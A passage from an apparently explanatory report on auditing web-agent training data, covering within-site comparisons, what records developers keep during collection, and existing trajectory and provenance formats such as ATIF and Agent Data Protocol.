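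The rule also fails when honest behaviour differs by site. A pharmacy may have a good reason to ask for a date of birth even though a kettle shop doesn't, and a student that never learned to provide one couldn't complete the pharmacy order. Sites also differ in difficulty. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), agents passed 2–11% of altered tasks on a copy of Reddit, while strong models passed 30–64% on sites for booking, coursework and patient records.

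A better comparison measures how much acceptance changes within each site. If removing the warranty's pre-ticked box lowers acceptance by 30 percentage points at one shop and by 25 at another, the auditor has found the same influence in both, even if their ordinary acceptance rates differ. This again requires changing each site, but a program that alters pages in transit can do that without the owners' help.

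### What to store while collecting

Most of these tests are impossible unless the developer saved the right material during the original collection:

- Everything the teacher received at each step, in the exact form it received it, including screenshots, system prompts and retrieved memories
- The teacher's full output, the action it issued and the action the software carried out
- Snapshots of the pages with their scripts and images, and of the server's data for any site the developer hosts
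- The version, description and raw replies of each tool
- The model version, agent software, sampling settings and random seeds, and the model's weights if the developer has them
- Every run that started, including crashed and rejected ones, with the filter's version, scores and reasons
- The time, network location and browser settings of each run, and who controlled each part of the environment

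Storing a million steps at one megabyte each would take a terabyte, which most developers can afford. Privacy is a harder problem, since a complete record of the kettle run contains the customer's address. Developers can avoid this problem by using invented customers during collection.

Existing formats cover parts of this list. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* defines a standard file for user messages, agent responses, tool calls and feedback from the environment, for use in training and debugging. The version from The Go Authors (2026) includes fields for the agent, its steps, notes and final measurements. These fields record the run but don't include a working copy of the website. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* has fields for the agent's version and model name, but its example lists the model name as "unknown", so an auditor should check that developers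 have filled in such fields.

*Agent Data Protocol* (2025) defines a common format for combining agent datasets. It puts source addresses in a free-form field for extra details, so a dataset can follow the format and still contain very little about where its runs came from. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) lists the model, tool versions, temperature and random seed among the settings to keep with a run.

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) gives the most complete description of a trial record. The record includes the requested and actual settings, prompts, trajectory, human interventions, software versions and the reason the run ended, so that researchers can tell a scientific failure from a technical one and regrade a run without repeating it. Rerunning a web agent would also require the page snapshots.

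Other standards cover how information about a run is passed on or linked. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes OpenTelemetry's conventions for reporting model and tool calls, and PROV-AGENT, which adds agents to an established web standard for tracing where data came from. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents a research assistant that records each action in an append-only log whose entries are linked by hashes. The paper also cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what to record about an agent run.

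Developers can avoid some later reruns by changing the environment for some runs during the original collection, while the site is live and the teacher is available. In a collection of 50,000 runs, they could send a random 2,000 through a program that hides reviews and advertisements or shuffles the order of products. An auditor could then compare those runs with the rest years later, even if the shop had closed and the provider had withdrawn the model.
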